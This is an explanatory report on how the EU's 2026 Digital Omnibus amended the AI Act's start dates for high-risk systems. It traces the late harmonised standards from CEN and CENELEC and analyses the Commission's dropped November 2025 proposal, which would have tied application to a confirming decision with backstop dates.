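# The Digital Omnibus on AI and the attempt to tie the AI Act's high-risk start date to the readiness of standards

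## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the standards meant to support them

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a European Union law of July 2026 that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Among other changes, it postpones the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the amendment on 19 November 2025. Under that proposal, the high-risk rules would have started only after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other aids to compliance were available, with a latest start date in case it never did. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead sets two fixed start dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028,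 whether or not the standards are ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the final text, lists the fixed delays among the main compromises of May 2026.

Across EU product law, legislators state in general terms what a product must achieve, and a separate technical document describes how to achieve it. The proposal rested on this division of labour. For high-risk AI, the legislators had finished their part by 2024, but the technical documents were late.

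### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act grades AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices and leaves most systems alone. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, and Article 6 sets out two separate tests for identifying them.

One test concerns products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full. First, the system must be a product under one of those laws, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need an assessment by an outside body before it can go on sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. This report calls a system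 that meets both conditions an Annex I system.

The other test is based on what the system is used for. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, whether or not any product law applies to it. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. Examples include software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

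Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and fits one of four descriptions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing for somebody else's assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common file format would presumably qualify, but a system that profiles people never does. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and it must register the system. A company can therefore be unsure whether the high-risk rules apply to it at all, before it considers how to comply.

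### What the rules demand, and from when

The high-risk rules are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Section 1 contains the classification tests just described. Section 2 contains the requirements for the system itself. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, lists them. The provider must manage the system's risks and the quality of its data, build in logging and write technical documentation. The system must be transparent to the people who use it, open to human oversight, accurate, robust and secure against attack. Section 3 puts duties on organisations. A provider must run a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for keeping its products in line with the law. Importers, distributors and deployers (those who use a system professionally, such as an employer with a CV-sorting tool) also have duties, and some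 deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must go through a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the Section 2 requirements.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after its publication, but its high-risk rules were to apply later. An EU law becomes part of the legal order when it enters into force, and people must obey a given rule from its date of application. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* gives the original timetable. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025. Everything without a date of its own, including the rules for Annex III systems, was to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" were to apply a year later, from 2 August 2027. The maker of the CV-sorting tool therefore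 had two years to prepare, and the maker of the surgical robot had three.

The date of application also determined which existing systems the rules would cover. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) restate the original rule in Article 111(2), under which the AI Act would bind operators of high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 only if the design later changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changed. A later start gives companies more time and also increases the number of older systems that may stay as they are, which is one reason the date mattered.

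### What a harmonised standard does in law

The European Ombudsman has explained that since 1985, under the "New Approach", the EU has limited much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act's requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III follow this approach. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC.

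Article 40 gives harmonised standards their legal effect. A system is presumed to meet the Section 2 requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards "the references of which have been published in the Official Journal", the EU's legal gazette (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). This presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standards cover, so conforming to a standard on logging creates no presumption about human oversight.

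A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, though it does not guarantee that a system complies. Ordinarily a provider must show that its system complies. Once the provider has followed a standard cited in the Official Journal, public authorities must "disprove conformity", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. For a company facing a vaguely worded requirement, this shift is most of the value of a standard.

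How far the presumption of conformity extends to Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is less clear than most summaries suggest. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements of Section 2, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission still requested a standard on quality management. In their 2026 amendment to Article 40, the European Parliament and Council refer to a presumption of conformity with requirements or obligations in both sections, but only in a new paragraph about future requests for standards. They left the original sentence unchanged.

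### From request to citation

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover and by when. The Commission adopted its request for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the law was final, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. Eight of the ten areas in the request correspond to requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity, and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the two bodies missed the original deadline and then an extended one.

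JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, join through their national standards bodies, and work by consensus. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors and can raise problems early, but they do not write the text. The committee may adopt international standards where these fit, and the Commission prefers that it does, but often they do not fit. For example, the Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, did not align with the AI Act, so it asked for a new standard to cover the quality management duty. The JRC found a similar mismatch in risk management, where existing international work mostly aims to protect the objectives of the organisation using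 AI, while the AI Act addresses risks to the people affected by it.

A mature draft then goes out for public enquiry, when people outside the committee can comment on it. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage, on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Standardisation of the AI Act*, a copy of a Commission page. After the comments and any revision, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

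At this point any provider can follow the standard, but it has no special legal effect. The Commission must first review the published text and decide whether it accurately reflects the AI Act. If the Commission decides that it does, it submits the standard's reference for publication in the Official Journal, with an annex that maps each legal requirement to the clauses that address it. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once that reference is published.

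The last step is needed because the standard is written by a committee that the legislators do not control, and until the review no public authority has vouched for its content. Without the review, the drafters could in effect decide what the law demands. However, the review leaves a gap of uncertain length between publication and citation. A company that adopts the standard during that gap still carries the full burden of proof, even if the standard has been announced as "ready".

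### Common specifications and guidelines

If the standards fail to arrive, the Commission can write technical rules itself, known as common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists the conditions. The Commission must have requested a standard, and either no standards body accepted the request, or the standards missed their deadline, deal insufficiently with fundamental rights, or depart from the request. There must also be no citation in the Official Journal of standards covering the requirements in question, and no prospect of one "within a reasonable period". A missed deadline is therefore not enough unless the Commission also concludes that the standards are not coming soon. Under Recital 121 of the AI Act, the Commission should also take into account whether technical complexity explains a delay before it steps in.

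Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. But a provider that departs from common specifications must justify its own solution and show that it meets the requirements to an equivalent level. Article 40 imposes no such duty on a provider that departs from a harmonised standard. Common specifications are also meant to be temporary. Once a harmonised standard on the same requirements is cited, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

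Guidelines, which give the Commission's explanation of the law, are the weakest of the support measures. Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026. Article 96 requires it to write others, including on how to apply the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. According to the European Commission's *Article 96* page, these must take due account of the relevant harmonised standards and common specifications. Guidelines and standards therefore partly depend on each other, and guidelines issued before the standards may need revision.

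Following the European Commission's guidelines does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. The Commission writes in its draft on classification that "The Guidelines are not binding." Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act with final authority, and it could reject the Commission's reading. National authorities are still likely to consult the guidelines, and under the 2026 amendment member states must take the Article 96 guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. A provider that had followed them in good faith would at least have a decent argument against a large fine, but it would still have to prove that its system complied.

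### Accuracy without a standard

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 15 gives no figure for that level and no method for arriving at one. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that they did not exist when the law passed.

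For the CV-sorting tool, even the choice of metric is open. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody is useless, but it is 95% accurate because it is right about the 950 unsuitable applicants. A tool that finds 40 of the 50 suitable candidates and wrongly lets through 60 others makes 70 mistakes, so it is more useful but only 93% accurate. A sensible provider would pick another measure, perhaps the share of suitable candidates that the tool misses, and would check whether it misses more women than men. It would then have to decide how many misses are acceptable, who judges suitability and what test data to use. A competitor could make each of these choices differently and also claim an appropriate level of accuracy.

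Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity are no easier to apply than those on accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

A standard would settle only part of this. The JRC warned that it may be impossible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It instead expected general requirements: criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, methods for measuring accuracy reliably, and rules on what evidence to keep. The provider would still choose a threshold, but by a procedure that an authority has to accept unless it can show that the result falls short. Without the standard, the provider invents the procedure, documents its reasons and finds out later whether an authority agrees. Authorities in different countries may also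 disagree with each other. The European Parliament and Council say that timely standards and guidance would reduce the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules across Member ...".

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may meet Article 15 in any way that works, but some manufacturers that don't apply them may need an outside assessment. Certain Annex I product laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43, the maker of a product with high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Section 2.

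Under the original AI Act, a requirement applied even if the standard for it was missing. The 2024 timetable required the provider of the CV-sorting tool to reach an appropriate level of accuracy by 2 August 2026, whether or not CEN and CENELEC had finished describing how to measure it.

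## How the standards fell behind the calendar, 2023 to autumn 2025

The European Commission circulated a draft request for the standards on 20 May 2022, while the AI Act was still going through Parliament and Council. It then expected the law to apply from late 2024 or early 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. The final request, issued on 22 May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. Under the timetable legislators later adopted, that deadline would have left fifteen months before the rules for Annex III systems applied, a reasonable time for the Commission to review the standards and for companies to adapt their products.

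The two bodies missed the April deadline. They had told the Commission of "significant delays" in a half-yearly report in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). In April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that "the work will extend into 2026".

On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request to match its wording to the final AI Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC had 69 days to meet it, although they had said publicly two months earlier that they would need until 2026. They also had two months to submit an updated work programme, which made it due only about a week before the standards. Euronews was already giving August 2025 as the due date in April, so the Commission had probably chosen the date while drafting the decision and never revisited it.

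The European Parliament records that CEN and CENELEC also missed the August 2025 deadline. JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, gave the deadline as August 2026 in slides for national officials, which the Council circulated in September 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The Commission's decision gives 2025. In the same slides, the committee projected its first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August that year.

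### What the Commission requested

The 2025 request kept the ten areas of the 2023 one and matched each to an article of the final AI Act.

| Requested standard | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for deployers | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
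| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, mainly the one on quality management.

To cover the ten areas on the Commission's list, JTC 21 planned five "foundational" standards, on a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, with further standards on subjects such as datasets, bias and computer vision. The plan does not list logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy or robustness separately, so the trustworthiness framework presumably had to cover them. If so, a delay to the framework held up standards for five of the ten areas.

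### Why the drafting was slow

CEN and CENELEC attribute the delay mainly to the difficulty of the subject and the number of people involved. The September slides describe the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. Organisations from more than 20 countries were taking part, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The newsletter adamleonsmith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timeline from the start. A group of that size is slow to reach consensus, especially when many members are new to the procedure.

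The committee also started work before the law was final, as Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, point out. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, almost 14 months into a schedule of about 23 months. It is unclear how much time the committee lost as a result. In 2025 the Commission kept the same list of standards but rewrote the requirements they had to meet, which suggests that JTC 21 had to revise its drafts rather than discard them.

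The content of the request was probably a bigger obstacle. The Commission asked for standards that would help to eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It also asked, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for checking compliance. These demands are hard to satisfy together. A laboratory can measure whether a toaster's casing gets too hot, but whether a CV-sorting tool treats women unfairly depends partly on what one means by unfair, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

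The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* raises the same problem. To protect fundamental rights, the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems. Civil society groups had doubted from the outset that these bodies were suited to this. Writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) warned in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request* that standards bodies may lack both the expertise and the incentive to serve the public interest, since some participants' business models may not serve it. The 2025 request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. This partly answers the objection about expertise, but it does not address incentives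 and may bring more people into a committee that already struggled to agree.

The standards also had to work for every kind of high-risk system. The same standard on human oversight would apply to a surgical robot and to credit-scoring software, and it had to be consistent with existing technical standards for products such as medical devices. The Commission accepted that the drafters could not consider every use, but it still wanted them to offer a range of technical solutions for providers to choose from and, where possible, guidance on how to choose.

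The committee also could not save much time by adopting international standards. The Commission allowed this only where a standard was compatible with the AI Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with "Union values and principles". ISO/IEC 42001 had already failed a similar comparison. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, according to adamleonsmith, so the committee had to write those parts of the standards itself.

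### Shortcuts in autumn 2025

By September 2025 CEN and CENELEC had shortened their administrative processing times and put more resources into the work. They had also asked national standards bodies to send better comments and to support newly appointed experts. Their technical boards, which oversee the committees, then made two more decisions.

On 30 September the boards stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The freeze was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards ended, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The boards acknowledged that some of the frozen proposals met a real market demand, but these proposals competed with the requested standards for the same experts.

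The second decision, taken at a meeting on 14–16 October, changed how the standards would be drafted and approved. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups that normally write the text would receive them "for information and final comments". The drafts would then go to public enquiry as usual. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standards without the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

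Several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from several of the key people involved. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone.

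This is a fair defence of the drafting group, since outsiders could still criticise its text, but a weaker defence of skipping the vote. Under the October decision, JTC 21 would deal with comments from a successful enquiry only in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a standard with a flaw that someone had pointed out during the enquiry. The Commission could refuse to cite that standard in the Official Journal, but if it did cite it, providers could rely on the flawed version for their presumption of conformity.

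Even if everything went to plan, the standards would arrive at least two months after the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a paper dated 14 October and written on behalf of AI start-ups and small firms, argued that even delivery in the first half of 2026 would have been too late, because providers would have had only a couple of months to apply the standards. The October measures could shorten the delay, but companies would have the standards before the rules applied only if the start date was postponed.

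### Missing authorities and certifiers

In the memorandum to its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission justifies moving the high-risk start date by citing delays in the standards and in designating national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which authorities would enforce the AI Act and what penalties would apply. Many missed the deadline, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposal. Some of the missing authorities were also supposed to approve notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. A country without an authority to approve them can have no notified bodies under the AI Act, so a manufacturer there would have to wait or pay extra to use one in another member state.

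Notified bodies also need codes that show which kinds of AI system they are competent to assess. The Commission proposed a list of codes only in November 2025, as part of the amendment. A month later, national officials asked whether they could go ahead without the codes (European Commission, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025). The Commission advised against improvising national codes, because this could create legal uncertainty, and suggested starting early with the proposed ones.

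The shortage of notified bodies, which carry out outside assessments, and the lack of standards made each other worse. Some providers can avoid an outside assessment only by following harmonised standards, so late standards increased demand for notified bodies while member states were late in approving any. In the same December session, the Commission conceded that the original timeline "did not match the time required for the implementation processes".

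### The campaign for a pause

The Commission's first public response to the delay was fairly relaxed. In April 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers if the standards were late, but he did not suggest changing the dates.

Poland, which then held the presidency of the Council, raised the idea of pausing the AI Act's implementation at a meeting of ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Pinsent Masons (2025) reports that a Polish government paper suggested "stop the clock" legislation for the Act's enforcement provisions, like the law the EU had just passed to delay rules it had already adopted on companies' sustainability duties. Also in June, the Commission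 said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

On 3 July 2025, 46 business leaders took up the demand in an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* lists executives from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral among them. The signatories argued that the EU's complex rules threatened both the growth of European AI companies and other industries' ability to use AI at scale. According to IAPP, they also wanted enforcement to wait for practical standards, an early version of the link the Commission proposed that November.

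Missing standards explain only part of this letter. The signatories also asked for "further simplification" of the rules and a suspension of the duties on general-purpose AI models, which were due to apply that August. JTC 21 was not writing standards for those duties. A government or company could therefore support a pause because it thought the AI Act was not ready to be applied, because it thought it was a bad law, or both.

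The Commission rejected the letter's appeal. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was not open to a general grace period "at this stage". The Commission held that position until November.

In the Commission's consultation that autumn, almost all the NGOs that responded, along with some standards bodies and citizens, said that a delay would send a negative signal to companies about to invest in compliance. Shortly before the proposal came out on 19 November, civil society organisations and trade unions published a letter calling for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act and other digital rights laws (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

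### What the consultations showed

The memorandum to the proposal counts 718 responses from spring 2025, 513 from the autumn and 106 from a panel of small firms. These totals overstate how much the Commission heard about AI. The 718 responses came from three consultations, only one of which was about AI. It ran from 9 April to 4 June and drew 230 answers to its questionnaire. The other two were about cybersecurity and data. The autumn call for evidence, open from 16 September to 14 October, covered the whole package of digital laws. The staff document counts 512 responses to it, rather than 513. Companies and business associations sent 63% of the responses and NGOs 9.4%. The small-firm panel ran from 4 September to 16 October, and about a third of its participants were in Greece.

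In the spring questionnaire, companies developing AI most often named a lack of standards, guidance or other compliance tools as their main obstacle, with 62 replies. Uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and which rules applied came next, with 52. Because the questionnaire combined standards and guidance in one option, the 62 replies do not show how many companies were waiting for standards in particular.

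Two smaller surveys suggest that companies worried more about unclear rules than about standards. On the panel of small firms, 30% said their greatest difficulty was uncertainty about scope and applicable rules, while 18% said it was access to standards, guidance or other tools. The Commission also surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early, and received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question on challenges, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% mentioned delays to standards. A standard on logging is little help to a company that does not know whether its product is high-risk. Such a company first needs the Commission's guidelines on classification, which had not yet been published.

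The Commission used the same survey to estimate what missing standards would cost. One fifth of respondents expected their compliance costs to rise by more than 80%. Another 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% a rise of 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34% from these answers and applied it to its 2021 estimate of providers' costs under the high-risk rules. It estimated that a later start would avoid €68–204 million a year in extra costs.

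The staff document does not explain the average, but it can be reconstructed by taking 80% for the top group and the midpoints of the other two bands, which gives 0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34. This works only if the 40% who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. The percentages fit a group of only 15 or 30 respondents, all from companies that had volunteered to comply early. The estimate supports the claim that standards save companies money, but the euro figures are little better than a guess.

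In response to the call for evidence, many small firms asked for guidance, cheaper assessments and simpler compliance, and did not necessarily want the law changed. Most businesses that commented on the dates, especially large ones, wanted the high-risk rules to start later, but they disagreed about how to delay them. Some proposed a grace period of about a year without penalties. Others, including medical device and machinery makers, preferred different dates for different sectors. A third group wanted the rules to wait until the harmonised standards were formally adopted and published, with suggested delays of 6 to 24 months.

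## The Commission's proposal of November 2025: how the link would have worked

Some businesses had asked in the consultation for the high-risk rules to wait until standards were finished. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 came close to this, but it capped the wait and did not make finished standards a strict condition. The link between the start date and standards was in Article 1(31) of the proposal, which would have added a point (d) to Article 113 of the AI Act, the article on dates of application. Parliament and Council later dropped the link.

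### The clause, phrase by phrase

Point (d) would have delayed all the high-risk rules in "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3" together. Even if the standard on logging had been ready a year before the standard on accuracy, the logging and accuracy requirements would have started on the same day.

These rules "shall apply following the adoption of a decision of the Commission". The countdown would therefore have started only with a formal confirming decision, even if CEN and CENELEC had published every standard on the list and the Commission had cited them all in the Official Journal. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, also stresses that the rules would have depended on the decision and not merely on the availability of standards.

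In the decision, the Commission would have confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". According to Recital 22, these measures "may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. They help courts interpret the law but create no duties themselves.

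The rules would have started 6 months after the decision for Annex III systems, such as the CV-sorting tool, and 12 months after it for Annex I systems, such as the surgical robot. Recital 22 justifies the difference on the ground that the original timetable also gave Annex I systems longer.

The rest of point (d) sets the backstop dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The rules would have started on these dates if the Commission had made no decision, or if it had decided so late that the countdown would have ended after them.

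### Working out the start date

The clause comes down to two formulas:

Start for Annex III systems = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Start for Annex I systems = the earlier of (decision + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

The table applies them to three possible decision dates and to the case of no decision. It also gives the delay, to the nearest month, from the original dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

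| Confirming decision | Annex III systems | Delay | Annex I systems | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 8 months | 1 October 2027 | 2 months |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 13 months | 1 March 2028 | 7 months |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 1 July 2028 | 11 months |
| None | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A decision on 1 July 2027 would have brought forward the start date only for Annex I systems. Their rules would have started twelve months later, on 1 July 2028, a month before their backstop. For Annex III systems, the six-month period would have ended on 1 January 2028, after their backstop of 2 December 2027, so their rules would have started on the backstop date.

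A decision on 1 October 2026 would have been very optimistic if the Commission wanted to wait for standards. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have theirs available in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the Commission still had to review them. A decision in March 2027 was more plausible, if the standards bodies met their target and the review took only a few months.

Given the backstops, a decision would have brought the start date forward only if the Commission made it before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems or before 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. If the amendment had entered into force just before August 2026, the Commission would have had about ten months to bring forward the rules for the CV-sorting tool.

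CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, an article from a civil society project, says the Commission reserved the right to accelerate the start of the rules. The Commission could have started them earlier than the backstop dates, but hardly any earlier than the original timetable. It could not have made its confirming decision until the amendment was in force. Even if it had decided as early as 1 August 2026, the Annex III rules would have started on 1 February 2027, six months later than originally planned, and the Annex I rules on 1 August 2027, one day earlier than planned. CADE also writes that the Commission would keep the power to move the deadlines again. This overstates the clause, because the Commission could have brought the start forward from the backstop but could not have pushed it back.

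In practice, the proposal postponed the high-risk rules to two backstop dates, which the Commission could bring forward. Companies would have known the latest date the rules could start, but not the actual date. If the Commission had not yet issued its decision by 1 March 2027, for example, a provider of an Annex III system would have known only that the rules would start between 1 September and 2 December that year.

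The link would also have narrowed the gap between the start dates for Annex III and Annex I systems. Annex I systems originally had 12 months more than Annex III systems. That difference would have fallen to 6 months if the Commission made an early decision, or 8 months if it made none. Recital 22 calls the distinction "consistent with the difference between the initial dates", which is true of the order of the dates but not of the size of the gap. With an early decision, makers of medical devices and machinery would have gained the least time, although many of them had asked for separate dates.

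If the standards had still been missing at the backstop date, the rules would have started to apply without them. The provider of the CV-sorting tool would then have faced the same problem as under the 2024 timetable, but 16 months later.

### "Up to 16 months"

The proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules by at most 16 months for Annex III systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by at most 12 months for Annex I systems, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Much of the coverage described the proposal only as a delay of "up to 16 months".

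The Commission added to the confusion in its questions and answers on the wider reform, *Digital Package*. One passage describes the timeline for all high-risk rules as adjusted "to a maximum of 16 months", while a later one correctly gives 16 months for uses such as employment and law enforcement and 12 months for products such as medical devices. Romano's article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, *EU Commission proposes postponement and simplification for high-risk artificial intelligence standards*, reported a postponement of at most 16 months. The trade news site CIO Dive wrote that the Commission was pushing the timeline "to 16 months", omitting the word "maximum" and giving no starting point.

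A reader of that last version could easily count the sixteen months from the wrong day. Counting from the publication of the proposal would give March 2027, and counting from the original date for Annex I systems would give December 2028, four months after their backstop. Recital 22 does little to prevent this mistake, because it gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk rules in general and mentions different initial dates only in its last sentence. Anyone who compared 2 August 2026 with the Annex I backstop would get a delay of two years.

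The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (February 2026), avoids the problem by giving the old and new dates for each group. But it uses "no later than" only for the Annex III date, so the Annex I date looks fixed, even though both were the latest possible dates under the proposal.

### What would have counted as adequate

The Commission did not define "adequate" in point (d), and the word does not appear in recital 22, which refers only to the "availability" of measures. In its questions and answers, the Commission wrote that the countdown would begin once the tools were "sufficiently available". That phrase seems to concern the number of tools, while "adequate" seems to concern their quality, so a full set of poor standards might be sufficiently available but not adequate.

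It was also unclear whether a standard would have counted as "available" once it was published or only once the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. If publication was enough, the Commission could have made its decision before compliance with the standards gave providers a presumption of conformity. If citation was required, a slow review by the Commission would have delayed its own decision.

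The Commission also did not set out how much of Chapter III the measures had to cover. Its request to CEN and CENELEC did not include a standard for the duties of deployers, such as an employer using a CV-sorting tool. If every duty needed some support, harmonised standards alone would not have been enough, and the Commission would have needed guidelines too. Its memorandum to the proposal lists a dozen planned items, including guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, the duties of providers and deployers, and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

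This is a good reason to count guidelines as a support measure alongside standards, but the wording allowed more than that. Because the measures "may include" the three kinds, none was compulsory, and other kinds might have counted. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the Commission describes the link as depending on "standards or other support tools". It could therefore have argued that guidelines alone were adequate. It would then have written the measures, judged them adequate and started the countdown without waiting for any other body to finish its work.

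However, the Commission's own reasoning would have made a decision based on guidelines alone hard to defend. In its staff working document, the Commission notes that standards, unlike guidelines, provide a presumption of conformity and, in certain cases, a way to avoid an outside assessment. The Commission could reply that the alternative was to wait for a committee that had already missed two deadlines, and that guidelines explaining which systems are high-risk would help some companies more than a standard would. The text of the proposal is compatible with both positions.

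Law firms read the condition differently. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) describes a decision that "adequate harmonised standards are in place". Most companies probably understood the link this way, but this reading is narrower than the proposal's text. Gleiss Lutz gives all three kinds of measure as examples of what had to be available.

Recital 22 gives the late appointment of national authorities as a reason for the postponement, but point (d) does not make their appointment a condition for ending it. Neither a national authority nor a notified body is naturally a "measure in support of compliance", so the Commission could have made the rules apply while some countries still had no notified body to assess products. This would not have affected the provider of the CV-sorting tool, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessment.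 But for the maker of the surgical robot, the lack of a notified body could have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of a standard.

Finally, a single Commission decision would have covered both groups. Suppose that by March 2027 the general standards suited hiring software but did not yet fit with the existing standards for medical devices. Confirming that the measures were adequate would have started the countdown for the surgical robot too, while waiting would have delayed the protection of job applicants because of a problem with medical devices. If the Commission had confirmed, the longer countdown for Annex I systems would have given the robot's manufacturer some extra time.

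### A decision without a procedure

The proposal describes what would happen after a confirming decision but not how the Commission would reach it. The Commission would not have had to consult the member states, the standards bodies or anyone else, or publish its assessment of the measures. Point (d) refers only to "a decision of the Commission". On the enforcement powers of its AI Office, by contrast, the Commission wrote in the same proposal that it "shall adopt an implementing act", a type of measure that normally goes first to a committee of national officials.

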